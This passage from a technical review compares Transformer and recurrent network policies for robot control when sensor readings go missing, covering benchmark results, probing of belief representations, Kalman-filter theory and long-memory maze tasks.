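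Peri and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate lost readings from the ten previous states, then passed its estimates to an ordinary policy without retraining it. In simulation, this usually worked better than inserting zeros but worse than modality dropout. They suggest that errors build up because a bad estimate leads to a bad action, which puts the robot in an unfamiliar state where the next estimate is worse.

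During a complete blackout, an observer cannot tell from a policy's behaviour whether it is inferring the state or continuing a plan. No new information arrives, so unless the policy acts randomly, the history up to the last frame determines every action until the next frame arrives. DeFog recomputes its action at each step, while Zhuang and colleagues' policy reads it from a stored sequence, but neither can react to anything that happens during the blackout. The blind cheetah may have been tracking its own state or repeating a running rhythm.

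A partial outage could show whether a policy infers its state or only follows a stored plan. If someone pushes a robot while its camera is off, its joint sensors still register the push. A policy that infers its state can use those readings to recover, but one that only follows a stored plan can't. Hu et al. and Zhuang et al. dropped whole observations, so their experiments don't include this test.

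### Real robots and unfamiliar failures

MSTA ran on a physical Unitree A1, but Liu and colleagues didn't make any sensors fail during the walk. They chose a reduced set of inputs and seven steps of history, which removed 71% of the tokens, and fine-tuned the policy for that set because it performed poorly otherwise. The test shows that a Transformer with one token per reading can run on a robot's onboard computer at 150 steps per second.

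Zhuang and colleagues tested a real robot on failures absent from training. A robot arm had to put a towel in one of two baskets, depending on the colour of a light that came on briefly at the start. The arm succeeded in 96% of 25 trials, and did equally well when observations went missing during the movement. But another policy that planned everything from the start succeeded 84% of the time, so the task needed few later observations.

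The clearest recent failures come from *CAP* (2026), a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Its memory is a recurrent network, not a Transformer, so its results concern the limits of using history in general. With the depth camera fully covered, the robot climbed stairs in all five trials but failed all five on each of the platform, gap and mixed-terrain courses. With the camera partly covered, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

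Training had included complete camera failure on stairs but not on platforms or gaps, so lack of training may have contributed. More fundamentally, a robot can feel a stair with its foot and adjust, but it must detect a gap before stepping into it. If the camera was covered before the gap came into view, the history contains no information about the gap. *CAP* also warns that memory can mislead during a long outage, because the network keeps predicting the kinds of terrain it trained on.

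Two other papers tested walking policies with degraded vision. *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026) tested an attention-based policy with more missing and false depth points than it had trained on, and its success rate didn't fall. With one front camera disabled, the policy still handled most terrains without retraining but struggled to climb high obstacles. *REAL* (2026) tested dropped frames, noise and a blocked view in simulation, where its policy could use past readings from its body sensors instead. The policy also ran on a real Unitree Go2, using the robot's own cameras and computer.

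| Experiment | What was lost | Duration | Share lost | Seen in training? | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Whole frames | 10 steps on average at the 90% rate | Up to 90%; 100% in one demonstration | Yes, at 50–90% | None |
| Yotsufuji and colleagues | Whole frames | 10 steps on average at the 90% rate | Up to 90% | Yes, at 50% or 80% | None |
| Liu and colleagues | Random readings | About 2 steps at the 50% rate | 25% or 50% | Yes | None with failures |
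| Liu and colleagues | One sensor type | Whole trial | All its readings | Only as random losses | None with failures |
| Peri and colleagues | One to four joint sensors | Whole trial | All their readings | Yes | Cassie |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Whole observations | Not given | 35–70% in simulation | No | Robot arm |
| *CAP* | Depth images | Whole trial | All images | On stairs only | Unitree G1 |

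Real failures are also harder to recognise than those in most of these experiments. Peri and colleagues assume that another system has already identified the failed sensors, and Liu and colleagues note that MSTA would need such a system. A jammed joint encoder may keep returning a plausible angle, which would give the policy no warning of the failure. *CAP* trains its network to reconstruct a clean depth image from a noisy, partly blocked or blank one, without relying on failure flags. In outdoor demonstrations, the robot also walked through grass that caused types of image error absent from the simulator.

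## Do Transformers fill short gaps better than recurrent networks?

Transformers sometimes fill short gaps better than recurrent networks, but not reliably. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' Transformer outperformed recurrent networks when sensors dropped out for one step at a time. Most other comparisons hide a robot's velocities or positions for the whole episode, and their results conflict. In these tasks, a few recent steps contain most of the hidden information, so a long memory is no advantage. In the experiment that comes closest to changing only the encoder, most differences were small, which suggests that tuning accounts for much of the larger differences elsewhere.

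### Evidence for recurrent networks

Ni and colleagues trained TD3 agents on robots in the physics simulator PyBullet, where the agents observed only positions or only velocities. They replaced the LSTM in an existing recurrent agent with a Transformer. Over 1.5 million steps, with ten runs per agent, the Transformer learned more slowly than the LSTM on most tasks. Ni and colleagues relate this to supervised learning, where Transformers tend to do best with large datasets.

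In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the same kind of comparison with five runs per agent and added the LRU, a linear recurrent network. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy scores 100.

| Robot | What the agent observes | LRU | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Velocities | 29.8 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Ant | Positions | 81.2 | 5.7 | 38.2 |
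| Cheetah | Velocities | 96.8 | 98.1 | 69.3 |
| Cheetah | Positions | 109.9 | 112.5 | 88.8 |
| Hopper | Velocities | 94.1 | 82.5 | 13.5 |
| Hopper | Positions | 147.9 | 184.1 | 23.8 |
| Walker | Velocities | 61.7 | 12.2 | 22.3 |
| Walker | Positions | 79.3 | 94.6 | 49.5 |
| Reported average | | 88.2 | 74.6 | 39.3 |

The text of the paper says that both recurrent networks beat the Transformer on all eight tasks. The scores contradict this: the Transformer is ahead of the LSTM on both Ant tasks and on Walker with velocities only. (The LRU's average is also slightly off, since its eight scores average 87.6.)

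Hopper accounts for 81% of the LSTM's total lead over the Transformer. On the other three robots, the LSTM averages 55 and the Transformer 46. The LRU averages 76 on those robots and beats the Transformer on every task, so the evidence of an advantage over the Transformer is much stronger for the LRU than for the LSTM.

The Transformer seems to have failed to train on Hopper when given only velocities. Its return was about 211, with a spread of only 8 across five runs, which suggests that every run got stuck at the same poor level. If the network had merely estimated positions less accurately, its returns would probably have varied more.

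With nothing hidden, the three networks performed almost equally well. The LRU and LSTM both averaged 140, and the Transformer averaged 135. Lu and colleagues conclude that missing information caused the Transformer's poor results. That seems right, but an agent with full observations can ignore its history, so the control can't show whether the Transformer is bad at inferring hidden quantities or its attention over past steps never trained properly.

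These two sets of results are not independent, because Lu and colleagues built on Ni and colleagues' code and used the same algorithm, context length and learning rate.

Ni and colleagues also cite a third comparison in support, but it didn't test a standard Transformer. In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) trained 13 kinds of network with PPO on 15 partially observable tasks, in more than 1,700 runs. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. The GRU did best, averaging 0.349, followed by two other recurrent networks at 0.259 and 0.255. The two attention models scored 0.138 and 0.112. Both use linear attention, which drops the softmax and adds each step's contribution to a running sum of fixed size, so they are closer to linear recurrent networks than to the Transformers in the other experiments.

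The POPGym average also combines short-gap tasks with card games and mazes. Even its hidden-position tasks are an uncertain test of memory, because a feed-forward network given only the current observation and the time step number nearly solved the easy version of one of them, a pole-balancing task.

### Evidence for Transformers

Kachaev and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in October 2025. Their TD3 Transformer beat the recurrent networks whether velocities or positions were hidden. GTrXL came closest to matching it.

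Some of the scores for competing methods came from *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate* (2024), by Luo, Tu and colleagues. For these tasks, Kachaev and colleagues' summary chart compares their Transformer with a GRU from that paper. The GRU was trained with PPO and the Transformer with TD3, so they differ in algorithm as well as encoder. In the original experiments, Luo and colleagues' own recurrent agent clearly beat this GRU on almost every task.

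The two studies may also have used different simulators. Luo and colleagues ran their hidden-velocity and hidden-position tasks in PyBullet, whereas Kachaev and colleagues describe theirs as MuJoCo tasks. Robots with the same name can have different bodies and reward functions in the two simulators, so if these descriptions are accurate, the studies' returns aren't comparable.

Kachaev and colleagues trained some LSTMs themselves under matching conditions, including the same algorithm and a context length of 10. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the Transformer succeeded in 65%, 99% and 94% of attempts, and the LSTM in 22%, 94% and 90%. These results suggest that the Transformer was at least as easy to train as the LSTM in this setup, but they don't show whether it fills gaps better, because no observations were missing in these tasks.

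### Different winners on two similar tasks

Smirnov and Gu (2025), in *RLBenchNet*, hid the velocities in two classic control problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the maximum score is 500. In LunarLander, it lands a small spacecraft. They trained every network with PPO for 5 million steps, with ten runs each and similar parameter counts within each task.

| Network | CartPole | LunarLander |
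|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, current observation | 49 | 17 |
| Feed-forward, last four observations | 459 | 190 |
| LSTM | 485 | 124 |
| GRU | 449 | 205 |
| Mamba-2 (a state space model) | 434 | 43 |
| Transformer-XL | 282 | 245 |
| GTrXL | 306 | 237 |

The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. The LSTM leads Transformer-XL by 203 points on CartPole, where the spreads between runs are 27 and 41. On LunarLander, Transformer-XL leads the GRU by 40 points, with spreads of 13 and 23. Both tasks hide velocities that can be inferred from equally short histories, so memory length alone doesn't determine which network does better.

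One possible cause is that the Transformer-XL keeps information across episode boundaries, as Smirnov and Gu write of their implementation. It stores 32 past steps, but an untrained policy usually drops the pole sooner than that, so much of the stored history early in CartPole training may come from earlier episodes. This would be less of a problem in LunarLander, where episodes last longer.

The feed-forward network with four stacked observations did well on both tasks, beating both Transformers on CartPole and the LSTM on LunarLander. An agent may not need attention or a recurrent state for gaps this short.

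### Changing only the encoder

Luo and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. Their agent is based on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that encourages varied actions. They train its encoder at a much lower learning rate than the other layers.

The low learning rate addresses a weakness of recurrent networks. When an update changes the weights slightly, the hidden state also changes, and the network feeds the altered state back into itself at the next step. Luo and colleagues measured how much an update changed the agent's actions. With the ordinary learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the change was about ten times larger late in an episode than at the first step, which makes the critic's targets fluctuate. Capping the gradients stopped training from crashing but didn't improve the policy, because the effects of even small weight changes can build up from step to step.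 Lowering the encoder's rate to 10⁻⁵ made training much more stable.

Their standard encoder was Mamba, a state space model. They replaced it with a GRU or a Transformer, kept the other settings the same, and trained for 750,000 steps on Cheetah and Walker with either positions or velocities hidden. The GRU and the Transformer each performed about as well as Mamba on three of the four tasks. Both also outperformed earlier agents of the same type, although those agents differed in more than the learning rate.

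This experiment is small and omits Hopper and Ant, where Lu and colleagues found some of their largest differences. It still shows that a Transformer can perform about as well as recurrent networks on hidden-velocity and hidden-position tasks, even with half the training that Ni and colleagues used.

### What could explain the disagreement?

| Experiment | Missing information | Algorithm | Token content | Layers: Transformer / recurrent | Context length | Training steps | Result |
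|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ni and colleagues | Velocities or positions, always | TD3 | Observations, actions | 1 / 1 | 64 | 1.5 million | LSTM faster on most tasks |
| Lu and colleagues | Velocities or positions, always | TD3 | Observations, actions, rewards | 2 / 1 (LSTM) or 2 (LRU) | 64 | 1.5 million | LRU ahead on eight of eight, LSTM on five |
| Kachaev and colleagues | Velocities or positions, always | TD3; PPO for the borrowed GRU | Observations, actions, rewards | 1 / varied | 10 | Not listed | Transformer ahead |
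| Luo and colleagues | Velocities or positions, always | Modified SAC | Observations, actions, optional rewards | Other settings matched | Whole episode | 0.75 million | Each level with Mamba on three of four |
| Smirnov and Gu | Velocities, always | PPO | Observations | 1 / 1 | 32 stored steps | 5 million | LSTM on CartPole, Transformer-XL on LunarLander |
| Vogt-Lowell and colleagues | Random sensor groups, mostly for one step | PPO | Observations, failure flags | 2 / 4 | 16 in training | 1 million | Transformer ahead |

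Differences in token content don't explain the conflict. Kachaev and colleagues' Transformer and the one that did badly in Lu and colleagues' experiments both received actions and rewards along with observations, and both combined everything from one step into a single token.

The choice of learning algorithm doesn't explain the mixed results either, because Transformers have done both better and worse than recurrent networks with both TD3 and PPO. But a comparison can still mislead if it trains the two networks with different algorithms. On fully observable robot tasks, Kachaev and colleagues found that PPO failed to train either their Transformer or a feed-forward network. A GRU trained with PPO could therefore do worse than a Transformer trained with TD3 for reasons unrelated to recurrence.

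Transformers did not do worst in the shortest experiments, as they should have if they only needed more training. They matched Mamba on most tasks after 750,000 steps and beat recurrent networks after a million, while Transformer-XL was still far behind on CartPole after 5 million. Too little training could still explain Ni and colleagues' result, since they measured how fast the agents learned and stopped at 1.5 million steps.

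Depth is also unlikely to be the cause, because a one-layer Transformer with a width of 128 did worse than recurrent networks under TD3 in Ni and colleagues' experiments but better in Kachaev and colleagues'.

However, those two experiments used different context lengths. When the task needs only two steps, the policy could ignore 62 steps in a window of 64, but only eight in a window of 10. The longer window may make it harder for attention to find the useful steps early in training, an effect examined in a later section. Context length can't be the whole explanation, because Smirnov and Gu's Transformer-XL stored 32 steps both where it won and where it lost.

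Another difference is whether the actor and critic share an encoder. AIhub's *Recurrent model-free RL can be a strong baseline for many POMDPs* (2022) describes separate encoders in the original recurrent agent. Kachaev and colleagues also kept them separate, but Ni and colleagues used a shared one. Sharing can destabilise TD3, so they guarded against this by freezing the critic in the actor's loss. They used the same design for the LSTM, so sharing would explain their result only if it harms Transformers more than LSTMs, which they didn't test.

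Attention might handle intermittent loss of observations better than permanent loss, because it can skip the affected steps. This would reconcile Vogt-Lowell and colleagues' result with those of Ni and colleagues and Lu and colleagues. But it doesn't explain why Kachaev and colleagues' Transformer outperformed the other models when the loss was permanent.

Lu and colleagues also found that recurrent networks handled intermittent losses better than a Transformer. They dropped random frames from recorded robot episodes and trained networks to imitate the recorded actions. The ordinary Decision Transformer failed to learn a usable policy, but versions with a recurrent or linear recurrent network in place of the Transformer learned one without the extra information that DeFog uses. This was supervised learning, so the result may not carry over to PPO, but it is evidence against a general advantage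 for attention when frames go missing.

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, hiding positions instead of velocities lowered the average score by 21 points for the Transformer, 34 for the LRU and 49 for the LSTM. These scores don't support the idea that hidden positions pose a special problem for Transformers because inferring them involves adding up velocities over time, which a recurrent update does naturally.

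Differences in tuning best explain why studies disagree about which network is better. Ni et al. and Lu et al. put a Transformer into an agent designed for recurrent networks, and the recurrent networks did better. Kachaev et al. ran experiments to choose their Transformer's tokens, encoder sharing and training windows, then found that it did better than recurrent agents that hadn't gone through the same process. When Luo et al. put both types of network in the same carefully tuned agent, most of the difference disappeared.

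Poor tuning may have held back the recurrent networks too. Ni et al. and Lu et al. trained all their layers at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, about 30 times the rate Luo et al. used for their encoder. Their LSTMs might have done even better at a lower rate, although training on 64-step segments gave changes in the hidden state less time to build up. Poor tuning also doesn't explain the reversal between CartPole and LunarLander, unless the same settings happened to suit Transformer-XL on one task and not the other.

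Where the returns are similar, speed and memory use are reasons to choose one network over the other. Across Smirnov and Gu's nine tasks, Transformer-XL processed about three times as many training steps per second as the LSTM. But it took 2.2 milliseconds to choose an action, compared with 1.0 for the LSTM, and used nine times as much graphics memory. Both are fast enough for a robot with 50 control steps per second, which has 20 milliseconds for each action.

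### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would train a GRU, an LRU, a Transformer and a feed-forward network with stacked observations, using the same algorithm, the same information at each step and similar numbers of parameters. Each network would get the same number of trials to tune its learning rate, depth and context length. Tuning would use different robots from the final test, so that no network gains from settings fitted to one task.

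Each robot would then have two versions of the task, one with velocities always missing and one with all sensors dropping out at random and flags marking the missing readings. Four networks, four robots, two task versions and ten runs of each combination would make 320 final runs. Training should continue well past 1.5 million steps, with returns recorded throughout.

If tuning caused most of the disagreement, the networks should end up performing about equally well in both versions. If the Transformer leads only when sensors drop out at random, that would support the idea that attention is good at skipping bad steps. If Transformers learn more slowly, the recurrent networks should lead at first and lose that lead as training continues. If the feed-forward network performs as well as the others throughout, gaps this short don't require either kind of memory.

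## Does the encoder reconstruct the missing state?

Transformers can learn to reconstruct hidden quantities when their training objective includes predicting them or depends closely on them. The evidence is much weaker for policies that learn from reward alone. A high return doesn't show that a policy has reconstructed the missing state, because a policy can also succeed by taking cautious steps or repeating a rhythm learned in training.

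### What would count as evidence?

One way to test whether the encoder reconstructs the missing state is to freeze the trained network and fit a simple model, called a probe, that predicts the true state from the network's activations. This is easy in simulation, because the simulator has the value of every reading hidden from the network.

A probe can succeed even if the network never estimates the state. In the hand-built attention example, one head retrieved a position of 1.098 m and the other 1.002 m. Even if the network had only copied these two old readings, a linear probe could extrapolate from them to 1.19 m by itself. Running the same probe on the raw window and on an untrained network therefore gives a useful comparison.

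Researchers can also train the network to output the state directly. This shows what the architecture can extract from the history, but not what it extracts when it learns from reward.

A more direct test is to change the history and see how the policy's action changes. Suppose the cart's last two readings were 1.00 m and 1.10 m, and the present one is missing. Changing the older reading to 1.20 m reverses the apparent motion, so the expected position falls from 1.20 m to 1.00 m. A policy that infers the position should act as if a working sensor had just returned 1.00 m. One that uses only the last reading, or repeats a rhythm of actions, would act as before. A stricter test of whether the policy uses the position estimate is to edit the activations from which the probe decodes position.

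### Recovering states with and without reward

Lu and colleagues trained a Transformer, an LSTM and an LRU on recorded robot episodes to output the state directly, with mean squared error as the loss. In one test, the networks had to recover the state at the start of the sequence, and in the other, the current state. The LRU and LSTM performed about equally, but the Transformer had larger errors in both tests, which helps explain its poor returns on robots with hidden positions or velocities.

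This was supervised learning, so noisy rewards can't explain the difference. The Transformer's low returns are probably due at least partly to difficulty inferring the state. The effect on control is harder to judge because the main comparison gives each error as a multiple of the lowest error among the three networks. A multiple of 4 would mean the typical error was twice as large, which could be 2 mm instead of 1 mm or 20 cm instead of 10 cm.

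Lu and colleagues also examined agents trained on reward, using a much simpler problem called parity. The agent receives a random string of zeros and ones and, when an end marker appears, must decide whether the number of ones was even. They plotted the hidden vectors with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together in a two-dimensional plot. The LSTM's and LRU's vectors grouped by the true state, which is whether the count of ones so far is even or odd, while the Transformer's grouped almost entirely by the current symbol.

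The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how tightly vectors cluster by true state. It was 0.10 for the LSTM, 0.12 for the LRU and −0.03 for the Transformer, so even the recurrent networks' clusters were loose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Transformer processes the whole string only when the end marker arrives, which is closer to memorising strings than to counting.

But the parity task does little to train a Transformer to keep a running count, because only the last action earns a reward and attention can reach the whole string at that point. In a similar task, where the agent compares the first and last symbols, the Transformer solved the problem despite scoring −0.02. A robot needs a state estimate at every step, so its training favors maintaining one more strongly.

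Radosavovic and colleagues published similar plots for a real humanoid's walking policy in 2023. The last layer's vectors formed separate clusters on flat ground and on a downward slope, and the network's activity changed when a foot caught on a step. The robot has no camera to detect the slope or the step. However, it takes shorter strides on the slope, so the clusters may reflect its gait rather than an estimate of the ground.

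### Locating a cube from joint readings

In *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic hand to keep rotating a 55 mm cube without a camera or touch sensors. The joints still provide information about the cube, because a finger that presses against it stops short of its commanded position, and the cube's weight pushes the joints away from their commanded positions.

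A teacher policy first learned the task in simulation with PPO, using the cube's exact position and orientation. The Proprioceptive Transformer then learned to imitate the teacher from noisy joint readings. It receives ten steps of joint positions and velocities, with one token per step, plus one token for the previous action and joint command and another for the desired rotation. Separate output layers produce an action, an estimate of the cube's position, and a cleaned-up version of the joint readings. The loss is

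L = ‖â − a‖² + 0.5 ‖p̂ − p‖² + 0.3 ‖q̂ − q‖² + 0.2 ‖v̂ − v‖²

Here a is the teacher's action, p is the cube's position, and q and v are the true joint positions and velocities. The hats mark the network's outputs. The last three terms form the reconstruction objective.

| Encoder | Cube position error, simulation | Rotations per minute, real hand | Drops per one-minute trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 13.7 mm | 9.33 | 0.33 |
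| LSTM | 15.6 mm | 7.00 | 0 |
| Feed-forward | 17.9 mm | 5.08 | 2 |
| Transformer without reconstruction | not reported | 4.75 | 5 |

Each policy encoder was tested in three hardware trials, in which the hand used its motor encoders instead of separate joint sensors. The Transformer located the cube more accurately than the LSTM. Lu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, so neither result establishes which architecture is better at inferring states in general.

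In a plotted example, the Transformer's estimate follows sudden shifts of the cube. But an error of 13.7 mm is a quarter of the cube's width, and Yao and colleagues don't compare it with the error from always guessing the cube's average position, so it is unclear how much of the cube's movement the Transformer tracks.

Removing the reconstruction objective halved the rotation speed and caused many more drops, so the objective helped control. But the ablation removed all three terms at once, and two of them train the network to clean up its joint readings, so it doesn't show that estimating the cube's position helped. The encoder outputs both the action and the estimated position, so the estimate isn't an input to the action. A better test would remove only the cube term and then probe that network for the cube's position. The network might still have learned something about the cube from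 the imitation loss, because the teacher's actions depend on where the cube is.

Rotation speed also rose by 31%, averaged over two sensor set-ups, as the window grew from 1 to 10 steps (half a second), though the rise was uneven.

| Window | Rotations per minute, joint sensors | Rotations per minute, motor encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 8.33 | 7.83 |
| 3 steps | 8.17 | 9.25 |
| 6 steps | 8.75 | 8.33 |
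| 10 steps | 11.83 | 9.33 |

With joint sensors, nearly all the gain came from lengthening the window from 6 to 10 steps. A better estimate of the cube's position could explain this, but so could the extra readings averaging out sensor noise. Yao and colleagues don't report how the position error changed with window length.

### Can a Transformer represent a filter?

For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the belief is a normal distribution, and the Kalman filter computes its mean. In its steady form, the filter's estimate x̂ follows

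x̂ₜ = (A − LC) x̂ₜ₋₁ + L yₜ₋₁

where y is the observation, A describes how the state changes, and C describes how the state produces observations. The gain L sets how strongly each observation corrects the estimate.

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, prove that one attention layer can stay within any chosen distance of this estimate at all times. Each token contains an old observation and the network's own estimate from that step. The layer applies the Kalman rule to every token, which gives a candidate estimate x̃ᵢ for each, and then averages the candidates with weights proportional to

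exp(−β ‖x̃ᵢ − x̃ₜ‖²)

The newest candidate, x̃ₜ, gets the most weight. As β increases, candidates that differ from it lose influence, and the output approaches the ordinary Kalman update. Goel and Bartlett also prove that a controller using this filter can keep the system as close as desired to the path it would follow under the optimal controller. This needs a separate proof because an estimation error changes the action, and therefore the later observations.

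The construction gets its memory from feeding estimates back into the network, much as a recurrent network does. With a window of one step, it is exactly the Kalman filter. The robot policies described earlier receive readings and sometimes past actions, but not their own state estimates, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They could still approximate the filter, because applying its rule repeatedly gives

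x̂ₜ = L yₜ₋₁ + (A − LC) L yₜ₋₂ + (A − LC)² L yₜ₋₃ + …

If A − LC is the single number 0.8, the estimate from before a 16-step window has a weight of 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%. Sensor dropout makes the approximation harder, because the best gain then depends on which readings arrived.

Such results concern what a Transformer can compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), which builds the Kalman filter's steps out of Transformer operations, explicitly makes no claim about learning.

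### Learning beliefs by prediction

Whether training finds a filter depends partly on the training signal. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) trained networks on hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs without actions. Transformers learned to infer beliefs in every model tested when the true beliefs were the labels, but did poorly at predicting the next observation in a model whose state depends on the whole history and rarely becomes visible. Plain recurrent networks learned even that model, and they trained faster and were more accurate throughout. Feeding the Transformer's outputs back in at regular intervals reduced its errors but slowed training.

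On simpler processes, a Transformer can learn to represent the belief over hidden states just by being trained to predict the next symbol. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small Transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The residual stream is the set of vectors that each layer receives and adds to. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final vector to the exact belief. The possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map reproduced it.

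The controls make this convincing. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs still worked on the rest. Shuffling the beliefs among the inputs made the pattern collapse to the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't produce the fractal from arbitrary activations. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

In a second process, some beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. The Transformer represented these beliefs differently, but the probe recovered them only from all the layers combined, not from the final layer alone. A probe of a policy's final feature vector could miss a belief spread across earlier layers. Shai and colleagues tested processes with at most five hidden states, and didn't test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs.

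In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) repeated the test with more realistic data. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea steered its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring, and occasionally switched to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a smaller Transformer on the text alone. A linear probe of the smaller model's activations explained 49% of the variation in the ideal belief about which direction was active. The probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew the whole process.

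A control network reached 41% on the same text, although it was trained on text that jumped between the eight directions at random. Most of the probe's success therefore came from recognising the direction in recent words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 8 percentage points to knowledge of how the direction changes. For a policy with a failed sensor, this knowledge matters most, because during a gap the policy has no recent readings to recognise and must predict how the state has changed.

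Other follow-ups extend the idea to several hidden variables and to games. According to Jerpelea, Shai's group also found that a Transformer learns a separate belief for each of several hidden processes, in nearly perpendicular directions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) sets out the theory behind this geometry. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) applies linear probes to a Transformer trained on poker games. It argues that linear probes are suitable because, under a fixed policy, the probability of any future event is a weighted sum of the belief's entries.

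More training doesn't always make hidden variables easier to decode. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), probes recovered unstated subgoals from a Transformer trained on recorded behaviour, but the probes became less accurate when the Transformer was trained for more than 100,000 steps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) encourages belief-like representations directly by training the network to predict its own next hidden vector.

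### Does reward teach the same thing?

Training for reward does little to make a network keep the parts of the belief that don't affect its actions. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) measured this in recurrent networks trained with Q-learning by estimating how many bits of information their hidden states contained about the exact belief. In a T-shaped maze with a 50-step corridor, this information rose along with the return, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return. When Lambrechts and colleagues added random variables irrelevant to the task, information about those variables fell during training.

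Training on reward can therefore lead a recurrent network to track the relevant part of the belief. A Transformer may learn something different because it can attend to earlier observations instead of storing a summary.

Nasir and colleagues ran the closest test of a Transformer trained on reward. They probed the features of agents trained with PPO for facts about the task, such as whether the target was visible and which subgoal came next. The agent trained on reward alone represented neither well, while the agent that also learned to describe its situation represented both. But the reward-only agent failed at many of the tasks, which may partly explain its poor features, as well as its low effective rank.

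A faithful reconstruction may not be the best input for a policy. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gave policies an approximate belief and compared ways of encoding it, with the same filter and learning algorithm throughout. Encodings that reconstructed the belief well were not always good for control. An attention-based encoder performed best, but only with suitable pretraining. Task-specific pretraining targets helped when they captured what the decision depended on, but could do harm when they discarded uncertainty that the agent needed in order to gather information.

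## How much history can a Transformer policy use, and when does more do harm?

In a simple maze, a Transformer policy can act on a cue it saw 1,500 steps earlier, and some navigation agents keep improving as their history grows to about 10,000 steps. But long histories take a lot of computation to process and can make a policy worse. The clearest cases come from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations instead of learning from reward. Demonstrations cover only a tiny share of the histories a robot can encounter, so a policy with a long context can learn patterns that no longer hold once the robot makes its own mistakes.

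### Remembering a cue

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees a cue at the start of a corridor and has to remember it to choose the correct turn at the end. Ni and colleagues chose the rewards so that remembering is the only difficulty. The agent receives a small penalty whenever it falls behind a steady walking pace, which makes walking easy to learn. A perfect agent gets a return of 1, and one that walks correctly but guesses the turn gets 0.5 on average.

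They trained one-layer Transformers and one-layer LSTMs with a form of deep Q-learning, gave them the whole episode as context, and ran each configuration ten times. The Transformers solved the maze at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, where their return dropped below 0.5. Guessing alone would have earned more, so they were also moving through the maze poorly.

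This maze suits attention very well because the cue is a single bit that always appears at the first step and looks like nothing else in the episode. Ni and colleagues also tested recall with images. In that task, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while and then has to find the square of the same colour. At memory lengths above 120 steps, the Transformers chose correctly slightly more often than the LSTMs, but both stayed close to the one-third success rate of an agent without memory. In longer episodes, most of the reward comes from the apples, so the agent has little incentive to remember the colour.

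### Fetching the cue

The Active T-Maze moves the cue one step to the left of the start, so the agent has to step left, read the cue and then walk right. Both networks failed at 250 steps in this maze, although the Transformer had remembered a cue for six times as long in the passive maze.

The two mazes require the same memory but differ in credit assignment length, the number of steps before a good action's advantage shows up in the rewards. Let Gₙ(h, a) be the expected sum of the next n rewards after taking action a with history h. The credit assignment length at h is the smallest n for which

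Gₙ(h, a\*) > Gₙ(h, a′) for every action a′ that is not optimal,

where a\* is an optimal action. In the passive maze, a wrong step brings a penalty immediately, so the length is 1. In the active maze, stepping right at the start costs nothing. After 249 steps, an agent that skipped the cue has earned exactly as much as one that read it. Only the last reward differs, averaging 0.5 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

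Attention helps at the end of the corridor, where it can retrieve the cue directly, but helps much less with the first step. Because Q-learning relies on bootstrapping, the final reward affects the first step's estimated value only through a chain of about 250 estimates, each with its own errors. Stepping left also increases the reward only after the agent has learned to use the cue, which it can learn only in episodes where it stepped left.

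Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the bottleneck, because the Transformers had enough memory for the passive maze and the agents reached the junction. That seems right, but reaching the junction doesn't show how often the agents had visited the cue first, so too little exploration may also have contributed.

At credit assignment lengths of around 100, Transformers did better than LSTMs, and adding a second layer helped further. Four layers were no better than two, and Transformers of every depth failed to solve the longer mazes. Results were similar in an image-based task where the agent must pick up a key early to open a door at the end.

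A robot with a failed sensor usually faces the passive problem, because it received the earlier readings regardless of what it did. It faces the active problem if it has to act specifically to gather information, such as by turning to look at a ledge that will later be out of its camera's view.

### GTrXL and its ceiling of 6,144 steps

Parisotto and colleagues split the 30 DMLab tasks into those that need memory and those that mostly require quick reactions. GTrXL, the gated Transformer described earlier, was far ahead of the LSTM on the memory tasks and slightly ahead on the others.

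They also tested GTrXL on Numpad, where a simulated robot stands on a grid of pads and has to press them in a secret order. Each correct press earns a reward the first time, and a wrong one resets the sequence. Once the robot completes the sequence, it can repeat it for more reward, so the return measures how well the robot remembers the order. The LSTM did badly on all three grid sizes, from 2 × 2 to 4 × 4, and got worse as the grid grew. GTrXL did much better, and the LSTM did not catch up even with twice as much training.

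GTrXL can use information from at most 6,144 steps back. Each of its 12 layers attends to 512 stored vectors from the layer below. A stored vector from 512 steps ago may contain information from 512 steps before that, and so on through the layers, which gives 12 × 512 = 6,144.

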